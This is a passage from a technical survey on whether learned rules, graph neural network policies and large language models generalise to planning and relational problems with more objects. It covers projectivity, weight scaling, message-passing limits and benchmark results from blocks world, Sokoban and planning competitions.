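In one of Poole and colleagues' examples, the total starts at −4.5, each object of one kind adds 1, and each object of another kind subtracts 1. When 70% of the objects are of the first kind, ten objects give −4.5 + 7 − 3 = −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.38. Twenty objects give a probability of 0.97, and forty give one above 0.9999. A policy that acts when the probability is above one half would wait with ten objects and act with twenty, although the proportions are the same.

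Poole and colleagues show that for a simple class of models, the probability either doesn't depend on population size or tends to 0 or 1 as the population grows. They compare this with film-rating data, in which the chance that a person is aged between 25 and 45 varies with the number of films they have rated. Nobody would expect a very large number of ratings to make it certain whether someone is in that age range, but a model that links age and ratings only through simple weighted rules must predict either that or no effect at all. *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (Weitkämper, 2021) reports that Mittal and colleagues later extended this classification and corrected part of it. The arithmetic with ten and twenty objects doesn't depend on the classification.

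These models include Markov logic networks, which give each possible state of the world a probability proportional to e raised to the total weight. Koponen gives examples where the weights hardly affect some relevant probabilities once the population is large, so weights learned on a small population lose their meaning. She also proves that the effect of population size can outweigh that of any fixed weight. For a rule that no object has two neighbours, raising the weight at a fixed population size makes it almost certain that every object obeys the rule, but adding objects without changing the weight makes it almost certain that some object breaks it. However, Koponen shows that the weights do determine what happens in large populations when there is only one predicate and it has one argument.

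In *Inference, Learning, and Population Size*, Jaeger and Schulte (2018) connect these problems to projectivity, a property from statistical theory. A model is projective if its predictions about any m objects are the same whether those are the only objects or part of a larger population. For example, predictions about the 100 members of a Facebook group shouldn't change just because Facebook has gained another 1,000 users. A random network is projective if each link has a fixed probability, but not if that probability is inversely proportional to the number of objects.

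Jaeger and Schulte give conditions on the form of the rules that guarantee projectivity. A program in ProbLog, a logic language with probabilities attached to facts, is projective if every variable in a rule's conditions also appears in its conclusion. The rule "edge(X,Y) if red(X), red(Y)" meets this condition. The rule "infected(X) if contact(X,Y), ill(Y)" doesn't, because Y is missing from the conclusion, so every additional object is another possible Y. If each ill contact independently infects X with a probability of 0.2, the risk is 0.2 with one ill contact, 0.67 with five and 0.99 with twenty.

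DERRL's goal rule for the blocks world has the required form. Its unstacking rule, "move(X,Y) if top(X), on(X,Z), isFloor(Y)", doesn't, because Z appears only in the rule's conditions. This does no harm, because each block sits on exactly one thing, so adding blocks doesn't give X more ways to satisfy on(X,Z). The required form is therefore sufficient but not necessary. Jaeger and Schulte call their own conditions for projectivity restrictive and take this as evidence that projectivity is hard to achieve.

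A projective model can still learn the wrong parameter values from a small sample. In one of Jaeger and Schulte's examples, the same parameter sets both the probability that an object is red and the probability that two objects are linked. Half the objects are red and there are no links. Samples of two objects give a best estimate of 1/6 for the parameter, but a full population of 100 gives 1/202, because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of objects. Separate parameters for the two probabilities would solve this.

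Definite rules, which have no weights, can also behave differently when there are more objects. Suppose a rule applies whenever at least one object is faulty, and each object independently has a 2% chance of being faulty. The rule applies in 18% of problems with ten objects and 87% of problems with a hundred. A harmful rule that rarely affected decisions in training could therefore determine most decisions in larger problems.

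But a probability should sometimes depend on the size of the population. *Towards Completely Lifted Search-based Probabilistic Inference* (2011) cites an example by Poole about a person who fits the description of a criminal. With no other evidence, the chance that this person is guilty is one half if one other person in a village also fits the description, and one in a hundred if 99 others in a city do.

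One remedy is to scale the weights with the size of the population, so that their total depends on proportions instead of raw numbers. In the example with a 70% majority, multiplying the weights by 10/n would keep the total at −0.5, and the probability at 0.38, for every n. Weitkämper proves that with scaling, the weights still determine the probabilities in very large populations for relational logistic regression, in which influence runs in one direction only, from some predicates to others. An algorithm can calculate these probabilities. Weitkämper also gives two examples of Markov logic networks for which scaling does not have this effect.

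Scaling suits a model trained on a random sample of a larger population, because the proportions in the sample should be close to those in the population. It would be wrong for another of Poole and colleagues' examples, in which people enjoy a party of any size if they know at least one sociable guest. The modeller therefore has to decide whether numbers or proportions matter, and data from a single population size may not be enough to decide.

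### The cost of checking every combination

A rule with v variables has up to n^v groundings when there are n objects. With five variables and a hundred objects, that is up to ten billion groundings.

Some ILP systems must list every grounding before they can start. *Inductive logic programming at 30* calls this the grounding bottleneck. In its extreme example, listing all the orders of the 128 ASCII characters would take 128! facts, a number with 216 digits. Differentiable ILP has the same limitation. Attaching background facts to particular examples partly helps, because the system then grounds only what each example needs, but this still becomes slow as objects are added.

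A program applying finished rules can use database queries to avoid checking most groundings. Suppose 100 blocks stand in ten towers of ten. With the floor, there are 101 objects, so the unstacking rule has 101³ = 1,030,301 groundings. A database stores the true facts in one table per predicate. The query can start with the ten clear blocks in the "top" table, look up what each block sits on, and combine the results with the single entry in the "isFloor" table. This finds all ten moves by checking ten combinations instead of a million.

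The speedup depends on the rule. The query is fast because the conditions share the variable X, and each clear block leads to only one possible Z. When conditions share no variables, every match for one combines with every match for the other. For example, one of the predicates NLRL learned for STACK, "pred1(X,Y) if on(X,Z), top(Y)", would give about a thousand conclusions in the same world. Soft rules also lose much of the speedup, because the query can't skip any atoms if they all have values slightly above 0.

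### Using the rules as advice

Rules that are unreliable on larger problems may still be useful there. In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026) use them to advise a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action, while it learns. For DoorKey, they took three rules that Hazra and De Raedt's system had learned in a 5 × 5 grid with one key and one door: pick up the key whose colour matches the door's, use it to open the door, and then go to the goal.

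An ordinary DQN takes a random action some of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Here, the rules influence both choices. When the learner acts at random, each action the rules suggest has a weight of ρ and each of the others 1 − ρ. With ρ at 0.8 and one suggestion among five actions, half of its random actions follow the suggestion, instead of a fifth. When the learner chooses by estimated value, it first raises the values of the suggested actions by a larger factor than the others. The rules' influence weakens as training goes on.

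Veronese and colleagues compared the advised learner with an ordinary DQN and with a DQN that received extra rewards for completing parts of the task. In 8 × 8 grids with one key, all three did about equally well. With two or four keys, the advised learner earned more than twice the average return of the ordinary DQN. In 16 × 16 grids, it was the only one with acceptable results for both one and two keys. With four keys in a 16 × 16 grid, all three did badly. These results come from five training runs for each method.

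Veronese and colleagues also varied ρ, the degree of trust in the rules, in 8 × 8 grids with four keys. A value of 0.8 gave better results than values close to 1 or values of at most 0.5. At 0.5, the actions suggested by the rules have the same weight as the others, so the rules give no guidance. Near 1, the learner relies too heavily on rules from a simpler task. Applying the rules added between 1.3% and 5% to the training time. The increase was kept down by the agent's 7 × 7 field of view, which contains few objects at once.

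Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, apply the idea to PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They tested two kinds of advice:

- The product version raises the probabilities of suggested actions whenever the learner acts. Doubling the probability of an action that had 0.2, for instance, gives it 0.33 after rescaling.
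- The loss version leaves the choice of actions alone and adds a term to the training objective that draws the network towards the rules.

In 16 × 16 DoorKey grids with four keys, only the product version came close to the best possible return. But Murari and colleagues also allowed 100 million training steps for this task, far more than any run in the DQN experiments, so the result doesn't show that PPO uses rules better than a DQN does.

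Two other tasks used rules that covered only part of the problem. In one, an agent has to bring both coffee and mail to an office, but the rules cover only the coffee. They send the agent to the office as soon as it has the coffee, even if it hasn't collected the mail. The product version learned fastest at first but levelled off at a return slightly above 0.65. The loss version started more slowly but ended with the highest return.

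In the other task, the agent controls a ball and has to touch balls of other colours in the right order. The rules cover only red followed by green, while the larger tasks add blue followed by cyan, and then magenta followed by yellow. With one pair added, the product version did best, reaching a return close to 0.6, and the loss version did worse than PPO without rules. With both pairs added, only the product version achieved higher returns. Incomplete rules can therefore help or hurt, depending on how the learner uses them.

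Fading the advice also had mixed effects. For the loss version, a strong, constant pull towards the rules often kept the learner from exploring enough, and a pull that gradually weakened worked best. For the product version, keeping a little advice to the end tended to help on the hardest tasks but slightly reduced the final return on the easiest office task.

These experiments support a weaker claim than size generalisation. The rules carry over unchanged to the larger problem, but the neural network that finally chooses the actions trains on that problem, often for millions of steps. The network's policy can't be read as a list of rules, and proofs about the rules don't apply to it. Murari and colleagues leave performance on new problems without further training to future work.

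## How far do neural policies generalise to more objects?

Some graph network policies work without further training on problems with more than twenty times as many objects as their training problems had. In the best results, policies trained with 20 blocks worked with 488. Yet the graph network that Hazra and De Raedt trained on three blocks did no better than random play when the number of blocks changed. All these networks reuse their weights for every object, so weight sharing alone can't explain why some generalise and this one didn't.

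### One round of message passing

A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each object. *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a relational version in which every embedding has 32 numbers, all starting at 0. In each round, the network uses the current embeddings of the objects in each fact to calculate a message from the fact to each of those objects. It then combines each object's messages, by adding them or taking the highest values, and uses the result to update the object's embedding.

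A toy network with one number per object shows how this works. Block c is on b, b is on a, and a is on the floor. For each fact on(X,Y), the message to Y is X's number plus 1. An object's new number is the highest message it receives, or 0 if it receives none.

| | c | b | a | floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
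| After round 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In round 1, the message from b to a is 1, because b's number is still 0. In round 2, the message is 2, the number of blocks above a. After three rounds, each object's number equals the number of blocks above it.

A real network has to learn its calculations from examples. It has one set of weights for each predicate, so the same weights produce the messages for on(c,b) and on(b,a). A fourth block adds a fact and a little arithmetic, but no new weights.

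Attention is another way to share weights. For each object, the network computes a score for every other object and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. The object's new embedding then depends on an average of the other objects' embeddings, weighted by these shares. The same network weights produce every score, so attention also works with any number of objects.

The output has to accommodate extra objects too, so it can't be a fixed list of actions. Ståhlberg and colleagues describe one solution, which is to estimate how far each possible next state is from the goal and move to the closest. In *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks*, by Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, the network instead picks the type of action, then the block to move, then the destination. With n blocks, it makes two choices among about n objects rather than one choice among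 about n² pairs.

### Why accepting more objects isn't enough

Information travels only one link per round. If the toy network stopped after three rounds, the floor's number would be 3 whether the tower had three blocks or a hundred.

Janisch and colleagues found that adding rounds helped up to a point in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto target squares. Results improved with each increase from one round to three, five and ten, but with 15 or 20 rounds the network learned nothing. Their network also has a global node connected to every object, so information can pass between any two objects in two steps. But that information arrives as part of a summary of all the objects, which may not show which block is above which.

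Tests on random arrangements understate how serious this limit is, because tower height grows much more slowly than the number of blocks. The most common number of towers in a random arrangement of n blocks is close to the square root of n, so 30 blocks typically form about five towers averaging six blocks each, and 488 blocks form about 22 towers averaging 22 blocks each. A single tower of 488 blocks would be a much harder test.

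Adding up messages causes a different problem. If a network sums the messages to the floor, and training problems never have more than five blocks on the floor, then a total from 22 blocks is outside the range seen in training. The network may or may not respond sensibly to it, much as Poole and colleagues' two curves agreed up to a population of 50 and then separated. Taking the highest message instead avoids growing totals but discards the count.

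Attention also avoids totals that grow with the number of objects, but it can spread too thinly, as a softmax over many actions does. Suppose the one object that matters scores 3 higher than all the others. Its share of the attention is 0.87 among four objects and 0.04 among 488.

### From five blocks to thirty

Janisch and colleagues trained eight networks by trial and error on five-block problems with random starting arrangements and goals, and kept the best one. It solved 98% of problems with 10 blocks, 78% with 20 and 54% with 30. It was allowed 100 moves per problem, which should have been plenty, since putting every block on the table and rebuilding the towers takes at most 60 moves for 30 blocks.

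The solutions also became longer relative to the shortest possible. On five-block problems, the shortest solution was on average about 99% as long as the policy's. With ten blocks the average was 87%, counting failures as zero. The network also did worse on three blocks than on two or four, so its difficulties weren't confined to larger problems.

For comparison, Yoon, Fern and Givan's single decision lists solved 91% of 20-block problems in 2002 after training on six blocks, and their voting lists solved all of them. Those rules had help from a planner with a model of every action's effects, while Janisch and colleagues' network needed only a simulator. The two blocks worlds also had different actions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the network was not clearly better than the older rules at generalising to more blocks.

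Janisch and colleagues got a more striking result in SysAdmin, a problem about keeping a network of computers running. Computers fail at random, and more often when the ones they depend on are down. The policy gets a reward for each running computer and a small penalty for each restart. A policy trained on 10 computers did almost as well on 160 as policies trained on 160.

This generalisation is easier than it looks. Karia and Srivastava (2022), in *Relational Abstractions for Generalized Reinforcement Learning on Symbolic Problems*, observe that the very simple policy of restarting any computer that isn't running already does very well. Each decision depends mainly on one computer and its neighbours, as in the traffic task, where each junction had its own busiest lane. Janisch and colleagues found that their policy had learned to restart some running computers that were likely to fail, but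 this gained little over restarting every failed one.

Mistakes are harder to undo in Sokoban, because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out again. After training on 10 × 10 grids with four boxes, the network solved 96% of new problems of that size and 89% of 15 × 15 problems with five boxes. An image-processing network called DRC solved 99% at the original size, but it couldn't run on other sizes because its last layer had a fixed-length input. Janisch and colleagues simplified the task somewhat by having a separate planner move the player to each box.

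The layers in *Neural Logic Machines* hold a value for each predicate applied to every object, pair or triple, and all groups of the same size share the weights of one small network. The paper reports perfect generalisation from small problems to larger ones in sorting, finding shortest paths and the blocks world. Storing these values takes a lot of memory, since the 102 objects in the 50-block task form 10,302 ordered pairs and more than a million ordered triples.

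Karia and Srivastava show that even an ordinary network with a fixed-length input can accept any number of objects if the input describes groups instead of individuals. Their program generates features such as "running" from the predicates and counts how many objects have each one. It also records which features each object in a proposed action has. With this one feature and two actions, "restart" and "do nothing", the input has four numbers even with 160 computers: the count of running computers, two numbers for the type of action, and one for whether the computer to restart is running.

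In Karia and Srivastava's tests on four competition tasks, the network did better than an earlier method given the same information when both ran on new problems without further training. The network is mainly meant to give learning on a larger problem a head start, and they report that this often reduced the experience needed by several orders of magnitude. The counts have the same weakness as sums, because a network trained on counts up to 10 may have to process a count of 160.

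### Different states, same output

Sometimes no amount of training can help, because message passing produces the same numbers for two states that need different treatment. *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two cars and a ferry. Car 1 should be in port A and car 2 in port B, and the empty ferry is at a third port. The two states are the one where both cars are in the correct ports and the one where they have swapped places.

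In both states, each car is at one port and has one port as its goal, and each port holds one car and is the goal of one car. In every round, the cars therefore receive the same messages in both states, and so do the ports. So the network must give both states the same value, although one is the goal state and the other needs several more actions.

Drexler and colleagues used a colouring procedure, the Weisfeiler-Leman test, to find such pairs. It starts by giving all objects the same colour. In each round, it gives two objects different colours if their current colours or their neighbours' colours differ. If two states end up with the same number of objects of each colour, no standard graph network can distinguish them.

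Researchers often describe this limit using C2, which is first-order logic with only two variables, plus counting. C2 can express "at least five blocks have another block on top", using X for the lower block and Y for the upper one. It can reuse its variables to follow a chain, but it can't refer to three objects at once. Drexler and colleagues note that features written in description logics, which many symbolic learners use, have a similar limit. Karia and Srivastava's features are written in description logics.

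A problem from logistics shows where three variables matter. Package 1 belongs in city 1 and package 2 in city 2. There is a truck in each city, and each truck holds one package. If each package is already in its own city, two unloading actions finish the job. If the packages are in each other's cities, the shortest plan has eight actions, including two flights. The colouring procedure can't tell these states apart, but this first-order rule can:

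- unload(P,T) if in(P,T), at(T,C), goal_at(P,C)

The rule has to link the package to the truck, the truck to the city, and the city back to the package, so it needs all three variables at once. Not every rule with three variables needs them all at once. In the unstacking rule, for instance, no condition links Z back to Y.

A network that can't distinguish two states can still choose the right action in both. In the logistics example, its estimate of the distance to the goal must be wrong for at least one state, but unloading both packages is the right way to start in either, because a package has to leave its truck before it can go on a plane. Drexler and colleagues also point out that a network that can't represent the exact distances may still represent a good but suboptimal policy.

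Drexler and colleagues checked every reachable state in small problems from 18 planning domains. In 11 domains, the colouring procedure could distinguish all the states that really differed. In the other seven, it failed to distinguish some states, including states at different distances from the goal. Keeping track of three objects at once was enough in all 18 domains. The check can miss conflicts that appear only in larger problems, and they suspect this happened in the Rovers domain, where earlier work had argued that two variables are too few.

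### Do the networks even reach the two-variable limit?

The ferry example raises a further difficulty, because C2 can distinguish the two states if it uses the ferry problem's predicates directly, even though the network can't. The sentence "Some car should be at a port and isn't there" needs only two variables and is true in only one of the states.

In *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning*, Chen (2025) makes this argument with a smaller example. It has two objects, a and b, and one predicate, q. The goal is q(a,b) and q(b,a). In one state the goal is already true. In the other, the facts are q(a,a) and q(b,b), and the goal is two actions away. Chen ran a relational network on both states with 100,000 random settings of its weights, and the two outputs always differed by less than 1%. He then trained the network on just these two states, with 0 and 2 as the correct outputs.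 Over 10,000 steps, the loss never dropped below 1, which is the loss from outputting 1 for both states.

This is because the network handles q(a,b) and the goal fact about a and b separately. Object a receives one message from each fact, but the messages don't show that both facts involve b.

Drexler and colleagues apply the two-variable limit to a graph in which facts have their own nodes, while Chen applies it to the original predicates, so they don't really contradict each other. But a relational network can't learn every two-variable feature of a planning problem.

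Researchers have several remedies for these limits:

- **Marking the goal facts.** Before the network runs, a program checks each goal fact and labels it true or false. This removes every conflict that Drexler and colleagues found in the ferry domain, and it also separates Chen's two states. Confusion between states at different distances from the goal remained in four domains: Barman, Grid, Logistics and Satellite.
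- **Combining relations.** Chen recommends graphs in which a single link between two objects carries all the relations between them, including those in the goal.
- **Supplying extra predicates.** Ståhlberg and colleagues added derived predicates to Logistics by hand so that two variables were enough. This is a hint of the same sort as "above" or "last" in earlier experiments.
- **Adding composed facts.** *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) has a program add facts about pairs of objects that are connected through a third. The resulting policies generalised much better than Edge Transformers, which use attention between pairs of objects and can in theory make all the three-variable distinctions.

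More expressive networks therefore do not always generalise better to more objects. They also need more memory and are harder to train. Aichmüller and colleagues note that adding composed facts is impractical in large states, because the input must include every possible pair of objects.

### From 20 blocks to 488

Like the early relational learners, networks that learn by trial and error struggle to start learning on large problems, because random moves almost never reach the goal. Janisch and colleagues tried to train directly on ten blocks and failed.

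*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) builds on a technique that changes the goal after a failed attempt. If the goal was to put a on b but the attempt ended with c on d, the learner can treat it as a successful attempt to put c on d. Ståhlberg and Geffner report further gains from representing states and goals as sets of facts, which lets the new goal be the whole final state, part of the original goal, or a lifted version of such a part. Fern and colleagues used random walks for a similar purpose, to produce goals that the learner could reach.

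Aichmüller and colleagues train their networks with the lifted version and add a short search to each decision. From the current state, the program tries sequences of actions and keeps only states where at least one fact is true for the first time in the search. The network scores these states, and the policy goes straight to the best one, which may be several actions away.

This helps with long routes. Each new town a truck reaches makes a new fact true, such as at(truck,town), so the search can follow the roads to any town and present the whole journey as one choice. MOOSE's rules can't do this, so its tests left out path-finding.

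The search becomes slow when there are many possible facts. With 488 blocks, there are 237,656 facts of the form "this block is on that block". The program therefore splits on(a,b) into "a is on some block" and "some block is on b", which leaves 976 possibilities. It counts a fact as new if either part is new. Facts mentioned in the goal keep their full form. Without that exception, the total number of solved problems in the table below would fall from 668 to 566.

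The program also puts all the states from the search into one graph, listing only the facts that each state adds or removes. This reduced the memory needed for training from more than 24 gigabytes to at most 4.

The table shows results on the ten domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition's learning track, each with 90 test problems. The plain network uses the same training method but chooses one action at a time.

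| Domain | Most objects in training | Most objects in tests | Network with search | Plain network | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 20 | 488 | 90 | 76 | 57 |
| Miconic | 21 | 681 | 90 | 84 | 90 |
| Spanner | 22 | 833 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Satellite | 32 | 402 | 88 | 51 | 90 |
| Transport | 34 | 354 | 86 | 74 | 72 |
| Ferry | 25 | 1,461 | 80 | 62 | 74 |
| Rovers | 28 | 596 | 67 | 27 | 78 |
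| Childsnack | 41 | 1,327 | 64 | 41 | 36 |
| Sokoban | 128 | 9,884 | 13 | 14 | 44 |
| Floortile | 40 | 1,022 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | | | 668 | 519 | 586 |

The plain network may be better at the blocks world than its result of 76 indicates. Moving a block takes two actions here, picking it up and putting it down. A solution that moves nearly all of 488 blocks once needs about 976 actions, and more if some blocks move twice. The policy had a limit of 1,000 choices, so it probably ran out on the largest problems. The network with search had the same limit, but one of its choices can cover several actions.

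The search also helps with the two-variable limit, because the network no longer has to evaluate the states in the middle of a journey. In a separate set of Logistics problems, with up to 26 objects in training and 60 to 120 in the tests, the plain network solved 25 of 100 and the network with search solved 97. The network with search solved none when each state was encoded in a separate graph instead of all the states in one.

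Any method that compares all the available actions is slow on the largest problem in Childsnack, a domain about making sandwiches for children. That problem has 47 million possible actions in its first state, and listing them takes up to ten minutes.

Looking further ahead seems to help outside planning competitions too. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) trains policies on graphs with 100 nodes and tests them on graphs with 1,000 to 2,500. Its method, which plans in large steps, outperformed the other learned methods on two tasks, and its lead on one of them grew with graph size. An ordinary deep Q-network, which chooses one action at a time, got worse as the graphs grew.

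### Why graph networks fail in some papers and succeed in others

A small change in training can greatly affect how well a policy generalises to problems of different sizes. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) trained relational networks on optimal plans for small problems. The networks learned Q-values, defined here as the number of steps in the shortest plan that starts with a given action. But the plans gave the correct Q-value only for the action the planner had chosen.

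A network can fit these examples perfectly and still be useless for choosing actions. In a state six steps from the goal, it can predict 6 for every action, including the planner's, so the policy has to choose at random. The trained networks came close to this across ten domains. Their average error for the planner's action was only 0.54 steps, but their predictions for the other actions differed from their prediction for the planner's action by only 0.71 steps on average.

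To fix this, Müller and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective whenever another action's prediction is less than one step above the correct number. In the example, any prediction below 7 is penalised, so a prediction of 6.2 gets a penalty of 0.8. The average difference between the actions rose to 4.69 steps. The table gives the largest problem size each policy reached before its success rate fell below 30%, up to a maximum size of 100. The first column is for networks that instead estimate the value of each next state.

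| Domain | State values | Q-values | Q-values with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 52 | 5 | 54 |
| Ferry | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Floortile | 8 | 8 | 60 |
| Logistics | 47 | 50 | 100 |
| Rovers | 53 | 36 | 100 |
| Transport | 72 | 46 | 100 |

If Müller and colleagues had tried only Q-values without the penalty, they might have concluded that graph networks can't get past five blocks. The input also affects how far a network generalises. With state values and the same training plans, the relational network reached 52 blocks, a network given a graph of objects and facts reached 37, and one given a graph of objects alone reached 14.

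Floortile, in which robots paint a floor and must not paint themselves into a corner, is another example. Aichmüller and colleagues' networks solved none of the competition problems. The researchers attribute this to the training signal, because networks rarely learn the exact sequences that avoid dead ends from failed attempts. Müller and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their relational networks learned from a planner's solutions and solved about 37% of the competition's Floortile problems, compared with 17% for a version of LAMA.

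A poor result for one graph network is weak evidence about graph networks in general. Hazra and De Raedt trained their network on three blocks with a single goal, a on b, so it could succeed in training without using the goal fact. Janisch and colleagues trained theirs on random arrangements of five blocks with random goals. The networks differed in other ways too, but the more varied training is a likely reason why only the second worked with extra blocks.

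Hazra and De Raedt's comparison is useful evidence about learning from little data, because both learners had the same few problems and the rules generalised far better. However, the rule learner also had handwritten constraints on which conditions could go together, which the network lacked. Janisch and colleagues' network had a different kind of help, because the program removed impossible moves before the network chose. Without this, training took almost twice as long, though the final policy was just as good on five blocks.

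Test scores also depend on how researchers choose among trained policies. Aichmüller and colleagues selected their blocks-world policies using problems with 21 to 29 blocks, which excludes policies that work only up to 20. This is sensible, but it gives the method information about larger problems that a learner tested straight after training doesn't have. They then ran the five best policies on the test problems and reported the best result, so the scores in the table somewhat overestimate how well a single policy would do.

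The systems were run under different limits. The network with search had an hour for each problem and the plain network had 15 minutes, while LAMA had an hour and 90 gigabytes of memory. Two other learned systems, Distincter and GOOSE, solved 589 and 502 of the 900 problems, but those figures come from earlier papers, where the limits were 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes. LAMA dates from 2008 and learns nothing from the training problems, so beating it doesn't show that networks generalise better than learned rules.

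MOOSE is a better comparison for that. Its tests appear to use the same Ferry and Satellite problems as the network's, since the largest have 1,461 and 402 objects in both papers. MOOSE solved all 90 problems in each domain within 30 minutes per problem, while the network with search solved 80 in Ferry and 88 in Satellite within an hour. MOOSE also learned its Ferry rules from problems with at most 8 objects, compared with 25 for the network. The network has the advantage in the blocks world, where it solved all 90 problems. MOOSE's guarantee doesn't cover that domain, and its published tests leave it out.

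## Can large language models solve larger instances, or write a policy that does?

A large language model (LLM) has learned from an enormous amount of text and code, so it can attempt a planning problem without further training. It can either write out the plan for one problem, action by action, or write one general program that a computer then runs on problems of any size.

Extra objects are more of a problem when a model chooses every action itself than when it writes a correct program. As with the early decision lists, rare mistakes matter more in long plans. A model that gets each action right with a probability of 0.999 would produce a flawless plan of 1,700 actions only 18% of the time. A correct program avoids these mistakes because the computer carries out every step exactly.

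### Writing out the whole plan

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* started a dispute over reasoning models, LLMs that write out intermediate steps before they answer. It tested them on puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models' accuracy collapsed as the puzzles grew, and giving them an explicit algorithm made no meaningful difference.

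*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the Hanoi test mostly measured how much a model can write. Moving N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At ten tokens (pieces of words) per move, the answer would need more than 300,000 tokens. In the comment's preliminary test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 instead wrote a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. The recursive solution is well known, though, so this doesn't show that the models could have discovered it.

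Another reply, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), points out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *The Illusion of Thinking* answers that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Neither objection explains that failure, since the puzzle is solvable and its solution is short. But these results are for models from early 2025 and can't show what later models can do.

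*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives newer measurements. Its most recent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, dates from 2026. The models were tested on 45 newly generated problems in each of eight competition domains. The blocks-world problems had between 5 and 477 blocks, whereas PlanBench, a common test for LLMs, stops at five. Each model received each problem in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, and had one attempt without any tools. A separate program checked every plan. The table also gives results for versions in which random strings replaced all the names.

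| | All domains (of 360) | All domains, random names | Blocks world (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 28 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 29 |

These totals combine problems of all sizes, so they don't show at how many blocks a model starts to fail. Several plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps in the lift domain, Miconic. In the blocks world, Gemini often put every block on the table and then rebuilt the towers, the simple method that Gupta and Nau describe. This method produces long plans, but each step is easy to choose.

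The models did best where the same few actions repeat. GPT-5 and the two newest Gemini models solved all 45 problems in Spanner, where a worker collects spanners along a corridor and uses each one to tighten a nut. In Rovers, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 problems, while the planner LAMA solved 34. The planners ran on a single processor core, often for only seconds, while the LLMs needed clusters of specialised chips.

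Models that do well on large problems can do much worse when the task changes. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), the stronger DeepSeek models did well on a set of large blocks-world problems, but adding constraints cut their performance by more than 50%. A constraint may rule out the standard method, which would force the model to find another.

### Writing a program once

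Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write one Python program for each domain. They gave it the description of the actions and two small example problems, and asked it to summarise the domain, then propose a simple strategy that doesn't use search, then turn the strategy into code.

A test program then ran the code on at most ten small problems. The code could fail by crashing, running for more than 30 seconds, producing something that wasn't a plan, or producing a plan that didn't work. If it failed, GPT-4 received the problem and a description of what went wrong. For a plan that didn't work, the description included the faulty step, such as trying to pick up a newspaper in the wrong place. GPT-4 could repair its code up to four times.

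The comparison was with PG3, a system by Yang and colleagues that learns first-order decision lists. The table shows the percentage of larger problems solved, averaged over ten runs.

| Domain | Objects in training | Objects in tests | GPT-4 | GPT-4, meaningless names | PG3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 9–17 | 70–100 | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Forest | 64–100 | 100–144 | 100% | 11% | 100% |
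| Gripper | 20–30 | 60–80 | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Ferry | 13–20 | 30–50 | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| Miconic | 6–30 | 11–150 | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Spanner | 9–15 | 30–60 | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Heavy | 3–10 | 100–250 | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Most programs either solved every problem, small and large, or failed on at least one small problem and then on all the large ones. A score of 90% therefore means about nine in ten programs solved every problem. Very few solved the small problems and then failed because there were more objects. Without the repairs, the score for Delivery fell from 90% to 10%.

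GPT-4's failures in Miconic and Spanner came from misunderstanding the domain. This version of Miconic has several buildings, each with its own lift, but the only evidence of this in the facts is which floors are above which. In Spanner, the corridor is one-way, but GPT-4 usually assumed the worker could walk back.

The rules had the opposite problem in Heavy, where items must go into a box with the heaviest at the bottom. PG3's rule language can't define "heaviest of all" from facts about which of two items is heavier. A Python program can count how many others each item outweighs and sort the items by that count.

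### Repairing the strategy before the code

Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, test the LLM's strategy before it writes a program, because a program that faithfully implements a wrong strategy is still wrong. The LLM writes the strategy as detailed pseudocode, then follows it on small problems, and a checker examines the resulting plans. If a plan fails, the LLM has to identify the faulty part of the strategy before revising it. If the program fails, it has to find the fault in the code in the same way, and if repairs don't work, it starts a new program.

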